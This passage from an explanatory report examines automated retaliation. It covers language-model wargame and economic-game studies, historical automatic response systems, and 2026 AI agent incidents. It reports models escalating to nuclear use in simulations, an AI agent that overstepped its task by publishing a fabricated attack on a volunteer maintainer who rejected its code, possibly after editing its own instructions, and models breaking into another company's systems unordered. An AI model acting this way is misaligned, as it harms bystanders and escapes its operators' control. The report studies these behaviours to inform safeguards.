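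Payne attributes the change to time pressure. He suggests that training which rewards harmless answers gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI, or fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the accompanying stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told to consider all options because defeat meant the end of their nation's independence. Those instructions might have led to nuclear strikes even without a deadline.

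The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6 percent of the time, even assuming the games were independent. Twenty-one games can show that these models can behave in a certain way, but not how often they do. All three models also now have successors that may behave differently.

If the effect is real, it matters for how the firm writes its rules. An agent facing a deadline knows it will soon be unable to act, which isn't true of an agent under a 72-hour wait. An approval that expires at noon on Friday protects the hospital from a strike based on old evidence, but it also gives the agent a deadline. An agent instructed to recover the firm's losses might then strike at 11.59 on evidence it would have rejected on Wednesday. The firm could avoid this by leaving the expiry time out of the agent's instructions and having separate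 software enforce it.

### Earlier wargames

Payne's results fit a pattern that began with two studies in 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, having each one play all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeats the experiment. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results with 12 newer models. In the second 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very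 sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

The wargame format may contribute to this aggression. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the harm to people. If that is right, a model that escalates in such a game might be more careful with a real hospital, though the hospital might also appear in the model's input only as an address in a log.

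### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test in which models make one decision per scenario instead of playing a game. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and gave them to eight models from American and Chinese developers. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

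The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

That looks much safer than Payne's tournament, in which nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, but part of the difference arises because each game involved many decisions. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each of about 31 decisions carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap is probably because each model in Payne's games was responding to a hostile history and gained territory by acting more harshly.

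The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 percent, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets a model's output vary. They also shuffled the order of the options each time, but found only a slight bias towards particular positions. They did not test people, so it is unclear whether human experts would be more consistent.

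Answers also changed with details of the prompt. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy between countries.

A model's decision to launch can also depend on the language it reasons in, which is harder to justify. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a rival with no nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that the rival could not retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. It launched in 93 percent when also instructed to reason in English, and in 37 percent when instructed to reason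 in Japanese. These launches were meant to win the game rather than to retaliate, but they show how much an apparently harmless instruction can change a model's decisions.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and its rate of nuclear use varied so much between them that a single safety rating seems meaningless. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. In Payne's tournament, it did so in one of five open-ended games and all eight deadline games. In Touchent's study, it did so in all 90 runs with an English prompt.

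### Inconsistency and standing authorisation

Whoever signs a standing authorisation relies on the agent to treat similar cases alike, but an inconsistent model can respond differently even to the same case. Suppose the firm's agent would strike in one out of five runs of the hospital case. A single test would then have an 80 percent chance of showing nothing wrong, and the firm would need 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one strike.

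Asking an agent the same question repeatedly can make a rare mistake likely. Suppose the firm lets the agent strike when the evidence is strong enough, and asks it every hour whether it is. If each answer has an independent 2 percent chance of being a mistaken yes, the chance of at least one in 72 hours is 77 percent. A longer investigation would then put an innocent hospital in more danger, even if the evidence against it never changed.

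For each decision, the firm could ask the agent five times and use the majority answer. If the agent wrongly recommends a strike in 20 percent of runs, the majority answer will be wrong about 6 percent of the time. But if the agent is wrong in 60 percent of runs, voting raises the error rate to 68 percent. Voting reduces random variation but keeps the model's usual judgement, which may be bad. A consistent model may also have bad judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

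It would be more reliable to have the model gather and summarise evidence and ordinary software apply the final rule. The software would apply the firm's conditions, such as an outside check and a signed approval, the same way every time. The model's estimate of guilt would still vary, but a high estimate could not trigger a strike by itself.

Inconsistency does less harm to deterrence, because a criminal group weighs the overall chance of retaliation, whether the uncertainty comes from poor detection or an erratic model. The hospital suffers most from inconsistency because it can't protect itself by behaving well.

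### Retaliation over tokens and profits

In economic games, where the stakes are a few points, some models hardly retaliate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) had groups of four agents play a ten-round public-goods game of the kind used with people. After each round, an agent could spend one token to take three from another. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of freely downloadable models.

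The punishment an agent received accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in the punishment it gave in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12 for every size of model. Agents also did not cooperate more when they could punish. Their contributions in the last round were up to 2.3 tokens lower, whereas in the human studies that Teo cites contributions were about 12 tokens higher. Three of the six models tended to punish the most generous players.

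This does not establish that the models are forgiving. Punishment was anonymous, so a punished agent could not know whom to punish in return. The punishment prompt printed in Teo's paper also lists only the current round's contributions and does not mention past punishment. If the agents saw nothing more, they had no reason to retaliate, and the correlation would be close to zero whether or not they were forgiving.

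Another experiment did give an agent a clear culprit. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a game in which two firms repeatedly decide how much to produce, and each unit earns less as total output rises. Each firm earns about 28 points if both produce 3.75 units, but if each maximises its own profit, each produces 5 units and earns 25 points. The two agents, both running on Google's Gemini Pro, could not talk to each other but settled at 3.75 units each by the fifth round.

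In round 6 the researchers forced one firm's output up to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and the other agent responded by producing 5. In round 7 they cut the first firm's output to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent immediately returned to 3.75. It punished the cheating once and then forgave it, much like tit-for-tat.

However, most of the punishment was in the agent's own interest. Against a rival producing 5.625 units, the most profitable output is about 4.7, so the agent had reason to produce more even apart from punishment. Going from 4.7 to 5 reduced its earnings by only about a tenth of a point. The cheat gave up much more by apologising, earning at most 22 points that round compared with 28 from cooperating. A hacker who apologises but keeps the stolen data offers much less. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines this difference by letting agents apologise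 and then tracking whether they cooperate.

Yao and colleagues tested a single scripted betrayal, so forgiveness may be less common than their example suggests. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier work in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, provides the broadest comparison of models. They entered models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's later summary, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous among hostile opponents, while Claude was more flexible. A firm that switched to another supplier's model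 could therefore change its retaliation policy even if it kept the same instructions.

An agent's record of past conflicts can have a similar effect. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of agents play a series of simpler games before a public-goods game with punishment. After each game, another model used the logs to write a strategic lesson for the agents. Groups with these lessons earned 27 percent less than groups that had played no earlier games. One agent refused to contribute from the first round because cooperation had failed before, and another, after a shorter series of games, punished the lowest contributor almost mechanically. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the groups earned more than those that had played no earlier games. The logistics firm should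 therefore be careful about giving its agent a summary of past attacks, which might make it quicker to blame the next suspect.

### Why the results disagree

These studies seem to describe agents that ignore punishment, forgive after one round or fight to the end. The studies placed the agents in very different positions.

| Study | What the victim knows | Immediate effect of hitting back | Result |
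|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Not who punished it | Costs one token for every three taken away | Almost no link between punishment received and given |
| Yao and colleagues | Who cheated and by how much | Higher profit, up to a point | One punishment, then forgiveness |
| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* | Who defected | Limits further exploitation | Depends on the model |
| Payne | Who escalated, but not whether it was an accident | Usually gains or protects territory | The opponent seldom de-escalates |

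Retaliation was most common when it raised the model's score and the culprit was obvious. A player who cared only about points would do the same, so the results can be explained without assuming that the models wanted revenge. They also suggest that the firm can influence its agent's behaviour through the goals it sets. An agent that gets credit for "disrupting attackers" has a reason to strike that an agent told to keep deliveries running lacks.

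The experiments also differed in their instructions. In a second game, Yao and colleagues told their agents to punish anyone who exploited them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that the wording of the prompt strongly affects how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in that game by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, and found that cooperation depended on the stakes. If a model forgives the loss of a few points, that is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious loss, such as the ruin of a business.

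### Delay, approval and attribution remain untested

No published experiment seems to have varied how long a language model must wait before it retaliates, whether it needs approval, or how good its evidence of guilt is. The accidents in Payne's simulations create doubt about why a rival acted, but never about who acted. The deadlines limit how long the models can fight, but don't make them wait before striking.

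The closest work on attribution, *Synthetic APTs* (2026), studies the attackers. AI agents imitated known hacking groups in simulated networks, and agents with the same training data and tools left identical traces, down to the sequences of commands they ran. The paper warns that investigators who identify groups by their techniques would lose much of their evidence, and that anyone with access to a model could frame an established group. The agents attacked and defended networks but didn't choose whom to punish.

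The logistics firm could run the missing test before it authorised anything. It would replay the hospital case to an agent with no connection to the outside world, making the hospital guilty in half the runs and the victim of a false flag in the other half. The runs would also vary when the agent could strike (at once, after 72 hours with no new evidence, or after 72 hours with an outside check) and whether the approver agreed, refused or never answered. Each of the 18 combinations would need about 430 runs to distinguish a 10 percent rate of wrongful strikes from a 5 percent rate. The total would be about 7,700 runs, or 2 percent of the number of answers that Jensen and colleagues collected.

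Comparing the two kinds of wait would separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence, which the experiments on people could not do. The runs in which the approver never answers may be the most useful, because an agent that treats silence as permission would change an approval rule into a veto rule without anyone at the firm deciding to.

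## The record of automatic response systems: nuclear, military and financial

Nobody has tested how a delay affects a language model's willingness to retaliate, but armies and stock exchanges have used fast or automatic responses for decades. Most of their systems follow fixed rules and few retaliate, so their record is only a partial guide to how an AI agent would behave. It is more useful for learning how people and machines respond to a false signal when there is little time to check it.

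### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating retaliation. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was supposed to guarantee a nuclear strike on the United States even if an American attack had killed everyone entitled to order one. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed an officer who helped to build it, described how it worked to KPBS (2009) and ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009):

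1. In a crisis, somebody in authority switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system tries to contact the leadership, and shuts off if it gets through.
4. If it can't get through, authority to launch passes to a junior officer in a bunker.

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that the bunker held three or four duty officers. They used a checklist to determine whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the leadership were dead, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

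Perimeter therefore combined a standing authorisation, a standard of evidence, a chance for the leadership to intervene and a final human decision. A radar error alone could not satisfy the checklist, because there would be no explosion. But the sensors could not identify who had caused an explosion, and the design assumed that the attacker was the United States.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the system could also launch without the officers. In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it and that nobody needed to push a button, according to the National Security Archive's *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had designed the automatic trigger, told the same interviewer that the head of the general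 staff had rejected it and that it "was never realized". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Surikov as saying that the rejection followed Korobushin's own advice.

Other accounts also conflict. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites a general who said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic launch because it was too dangerous, and several officials who said the trigger was deployed but would be active only in a crisis. The command rockets seem to have been real, but it is uncertain whether the fully automatic trigger was. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

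Keeping the system off outside a crisis is a weak safeguard because it depends on what officials count as a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined Korobushin's interview, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period", and by that standard the system could have stayed on for years.

### How a doomsday machine could buy time

Thompson and Hoffman both argue that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. By Korobushin's figures, satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviets considered an attack confirmed only when radar detected it, about 14 minutes before impact. A leader who expected to be dead in 14 minutes had to either launch on a warning that might be false or risk never retaliating. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait, because the officers in the bunker would retaliate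 if the warning was real and nothing would happen if it was false.

This would explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if it was meant to deter the Americans. Thompson also says that the Soviets were habitually secretive and feared that the United States would disable or trick the system. He believes Perimeter made the world safer overall. That is plausible, because it could let Soviet leaders wait before retaliating, as submarines let a president wait. But none of these accounts identifies an occasion when a Soviet leader held back because Perimeter was on.

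The danger was that a warhead might explode by accident at a Soviet base during a crisis, while the lines to Moscow were down for some other reason. The officers could then have ticked every item on their checklist without being able to ask Moscow whether an attack was under way.

### Five missiles, or two thousand

Early-warning crews have to judge whether an attack is real before anything has exploded. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites when the satellites signalled five American missile launches. Petrov decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana had set off the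 satellite's sensors.

He also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, and notes that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. An officer who knew less about it might have trusted it more.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything, and several levels of command above him would have assessed the warning. Some specialists believe that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before retaliating, although Korobushin said he had helped build a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack.

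Petrov's reasoning would not have worked for the American false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by the former defence secretary Robert Gates on what followed. President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Convinced that the United States had to hit back, he was a minute from calling Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. By then, ten fighters were in the air and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

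A computer fault caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a count of the missiles it had detected, normally zero, partly to check that the lines worked. On 3 June 1980 a failing chip worth 46 cents began to replace some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next half hour. At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, crews had orders to board their bombers and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but new numbers kept appearing. At one point, a Pentagon screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

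Everyone on the conference call soon agreed that the data were wrong, but they still moved to a higher level of alert at 2.49. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault recurred three days later, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, although NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error.

These people were in the loop and could see direct sensor data that showed no attack, but their procedures still gave great weight to the screen and had no simple step for declaring it broken. The reconstruction and Petrov's case suggest that an approver needs permission to distrust the machine and enough knowledge of it to do so.

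The Joint Chiefs of Staff then tightened the rules in June 1980, barring commanders from raising the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a military history at the National Security Archive. The rule required independent evidence even for steps that commanders could reverse. Starting a bomber's engines does no damage, but a rival may see it as preparation for an attack. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, an official would say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

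### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States needs an automatic response system because newer Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president too little time to assess an attack and respond. They note that the American command system dates from a time when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, and they warn that an enemy who believed the president would lack time to respond might be tempted to strike. They propose an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct it (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux*, 2019). Five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they argued that China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's expansion had increased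 the need.

Depp and Scharre reply that a country could deal with the same threats more safely by strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Russia automated because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order. He thinks the United States would gain little from doing the same, since its crews train to follow such an order and it has plans for the loss of its leaders. Training a warning system is also a problem because, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, there are hardly any real attacks to learn from and developers would have to use simulated ones.

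AI may not give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop whose participants worried that rapid AI analysis could push leaders to decide faster. They also noted that governments had no agreed way to compare AI with other means of gaining time.

The replies depend heavily on submarines staying hidden. McGuire himself says planners can't count on that over the next five to ten years, because AI is getting better at picking faint signals out of noise. Horowitz expects governments to take more risks with automation when they are less confident that their weapons would survive. Lowther and McGiffin's case could therefore become stronger.

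Even then, it would not obviously favour a fast system. A system that waits for explosions and a loss of contact would address the fear that an attack will kill the president, with much less risk from false warnings. Speed helps mainly if the weapons would not survive the attack. A truly automatic launch would also conflict with American promises of human control, and the surveys described earlier suggest that it would add little credibility.

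### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Speed is easier to justify in air defence, because an incoming missile will hit something if nobody intercepts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Depp and Scharre note that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the highly automated systems they were supposed to control.

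The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, the battery had no link to the wider network, and its crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

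The Patriots rarely made such mistakes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the first month and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. The Patriots fired on two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. Yet those two made up 18 percent of the Patriots' eleven targets, because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The logistics firm's agent would face the same problem, since almost all the computers that connect to its network are harmless.

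These shootings were mistaken interceptions, not retaliation, so they don't show that people retaliate badly. A retaliating agent could make the same identification errors, but it wouldn't have the Patriot crew's excuse of having to decide quickly, because retaliation can wait.

### Counterattacks in cyberspace

There is almost no public information about the results of automatic cyber-retaliation by governments. Edward Snowden described the National Security Agency's MonsterMind program as still in development, the agency declined to comment, and no public evidence shows that MonsterMind ever launched a counterattack. Besides the risk of hitting a Russian hospital, Snowden objected that the program threatened privacy. He argued that to recognise attacks, the agency would have to analyse all traffic entering the United States, including private communications.

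Documented cases of private hack-back are also rare, partly because a company that reported one might be confessing to a crime. One fairly successful case came to light in 2010, when *The New York Times* reported that Google engineers investigating a theft of the company's data had gained access to a computer in Taiwan. They used that access to learn who else had been attacked, and found evidence of attacks on more than 30 other companies. Nobody reported any damage to outsiders.

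In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. Its search for infected machines overloaded networks, including the one Air Canada used to check in passengers. Welchia was not aimed at the airline, and its author may have meant well.

Blue Security retaliated against spam without breaking into anything. Its roughly half a million members used software that sent complaints to the websites advertised in the spam they received, enough to burden the sites. In May 2006 a spammer responded by flooding the company's site with traffic. Blue Security redirected its web address to a blog hosted by another company, Six Apart, and the redirected traffic knocked out millions of other people's blogs for hours. Blue Security closed within weeks, saying it did not want to continue an escalating war. The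 complaints were a mild response and reached roughly the right targets, but the counterattack and the company's attempt to escape it hurt bystanders.

Court approval does not prevent such damage either. In June 2014 a US court let Microsoft take control of 22 web domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service was used by both criminals and ordinary customers. Microsoft planned to block only the criminals, but a technical error cut off legitimate users too. No-IP put their number at about 1.8 million. Microsoft was able to return the domains within days because it had redirected traffic without destroying anything.

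Correct attribution is not enough to protect outsiders from a counterattack. Blue Security, Microsoft and Welchia's author all aimed at real offenders, but the harm spread through systems that offenders and bystanders shared. These cases are too few to show how often counterattacks hit outsiders.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Finance offers the best measurements of how a pause affects interacting machines. At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to a joint report US regulators published that September, high-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000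 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, finished the day down 3.2 percent.

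The timing suggests that the five-second pause in Chicago was enough to break the loop, though buyers might have returned anyway. Individual shares kept falling afterwards. Many trading firms' programs had shut off automatically so that the data could be checked. Unlike the market-wide pause, which seems to have helped, these separate shutdowns made matters worse by removing buyers when sellers needed them. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their pre-crash levels.

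Deception may also have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash by creating a false impression of selling pressure. How much they contributed is disputed, but the case shows that outsiders can manipulate a fast system by learning what it reacts to.

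From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Since 2013, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 has stopped the whole stock market for 15 minutes. The later evidence on such halts is mixed:

| Date | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2015 | Nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 US shares and funds in one day | Many separate pauses can cause confusion, because traders can't value a fund while its shares are paused |
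| January 2016 | China introduced market-wide halts, closed its markets early twice in four days, then dropped the rule | Traders may rush to sell before a halt they can see coming |
| March 2020 | The US market halted on four days during the pandemic panic, and never fell far enough to trigger the next halt | Halts can work in an orderly way, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them |

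On 7 January 2016, Chinese stock trading stopped for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 percent. About two minutes after it resumed, the fall reached 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. The pause had added little information, and sellers knew they might have only one more chance to sell. GPT-5.2 may have escalated near the end of Payne's wargames because it, too, had few chances left to act.

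Trading halts are an imperfect model for pausing retaliation because an exchange can stop all its traders at once and cancel their worst trades the next day. Two governments, or two companies in different countries, usually have no such authority above them, so they would have to agree on a pause beforehand or each build one into its own system. A defender who pauses retaliation alone does not worsen the conflict the way a buyer who withdraws worsens a market fall, as long as the defender keeps containing the attack.

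### What the record leaves out

People remember near misses, especially those with a hero, better than the many alarms that officers correctly dismissed in seconds. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches, and treated nearly all of them as routine. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings* disputes the idea that the American alarms nearly led to war. He has a point, since every alarm in the record ended without a launch.

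Secret failures distort the record in the other direction. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record false messages caused by its own computers, although it estimated that they occurred two or three times a year. In October 1979 the military mistakenly reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. New details were still emerging in 2022, when the National Security Archive published *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Much less is public about Soviet alarms, and companies have good reason to hide a hack-back that went wrong.

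In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. No false alarm has started a nuclear war in the 66 years since, but this is weak evidence that the systems are safe, partly because such a war would leave few people to record it. Even if the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without one would have been about 51 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would have been about 7 percent.

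Exchanges avoid much of this bias because they record every trade, whether or not anything goes wrong. The logistics firm could do the same by running its agent for a year without the power to strike and logging each time it would have struck. Investigators could then check all the suspects, including those the agent would not have struck.

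## AI agent incidents of 2026: a retaliation and an attack nobody ordered

Two incidents in 2026 gave more direct evidence than experiments or older machines can of what AI agents will do when someone obstructs or attacks them. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The July attack was not retaliation, but it shows how little a victim may know about an autonomous attacker when an automatic system would strike back.

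### A rejected contribution

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that poor code written with AI tools had been taking up so much of the maintainers' time that they began requiring every contribution to have a person behind it who understood the change.

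The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets AI models act on the internet with little supervision. It submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use to attract new contributors. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

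The agent then searched for Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It invented some of the details in the post. It posted a link under the closed request and told him to "judge the code, not the coder".

The post is dated 11 February 2026. A second post, "Two Hours of War", listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". If its title is accurate, the exchange took about two hours, but the agent invents details, so the title may be unreliable. The agent had apologised by 12 February, when Willison wrote about the incident. It continued to offer code to other projects.

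### How far the attack was the agent's own

Shambaugh thinks probably nobody told the agent to attack him, since people often start an OpenClaw agent and don't look at it again for a week. Willison was less sure. He thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do by itself, but pointed out that its owner could easily have prompted it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later account on Longterm Wiki, this meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing.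 The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file, SOUL.md. The operator said this file had come to include the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but could not say which model had added or changed some of them. If this account is true, nobody ordered the attack, but the agent was following combative instructions that a model may have written. The operator has an obvious reason to play down their own part, and only the agent's full logs could show whether they ordered the post. If they did, the incident was ordinary harassment carried out through an AI agent.

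The agent's goal can explain the attack, even without an order or hurt feelings. The agent described its mission as creating value through code, and the maintainer blocked that mission by refusing its code. Language models in the experiments also retaliated most often when doing so served their goal and the culprit was obvious.

### No delay, no approval and a disproportionate response

The post counts as retaliation because the agent treated the refusal as a harm and attacked the person responsible. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

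The agent could easily identify who had closed the request because his name was on the decision. But it wrongly believed he had wronged it. It attributed the refusal to prejudice, when the project had a rule that applied to any contribution without a person behind it. If the standard of evidence for retaliating had required only proof of who closed the request, the agent would have fully met it, and the attack would have been allowed. An agent also needs evidence that the act was wrongful, as international law requires of states before they take countermeasures.

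Nothing required the agent to wait before publishing. A delay with no new information would probably have left its draft unchanged. The agent apologised after people had responded, so their comments may have changed its output, although language models often apologise when criticised. A 72-hour wait would also have given the operator time to read the draft, but the operator left the agent running for six days after it attacked a stranger and so might not have read it. If the operator only had a veto, the post could well have appeared on 14 February anyway, whereas a design requiring approval would have kept it unpublished until the operator agreed.

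The operator said nobody approved the post, and permission to contribute code does not include permission to attack people who reject it. The instruction "Don't stand down" shows how someone can give an agent a standing authorisation by accident. Whoever wrote it may have meant that the agent should defend its code in a technical argument, but it does not limit whom the agent may confront, or how. Shambaugh also raised the possibility that the agent had written part of its own personality file. An agent that can edit its instructions can widen its own authority, so the logistics firm should keep its agent's limits where the agent cannot change them.

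The response was also far out of proportion to the rejection of a minor code change. The agent could have asked for an explanation or published its own modified copy of matplotlib, as open-source licences allow. Instead, it attacked a named person's character on a public page that employers and their AI tools might find years later.

The apology could not undo the damage. The Decoder reports Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, especially when they had followed a link to its post rather than to his reply. Within days of the attack, the news site Ars Technica published an article about it that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. He believed that an AI tool had invented them.

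The attack failed to coerce Shambaugh, and he calls it ineffectual. He thinks it would work today on someone with more to hide, so this one failure is no reason to expect agents to learn that retaliation doesn't work.

Shambaugh could hardly have retaliated. He writes that in practice nobody can find out whose computer such an agent runs on, and that no company could have switched it off. He replied in public, said he wasn't upset, and invited the operator to contact him anonymously. Keeping the pull request closed had already protected matplotlib.

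### What Hugging Face could see

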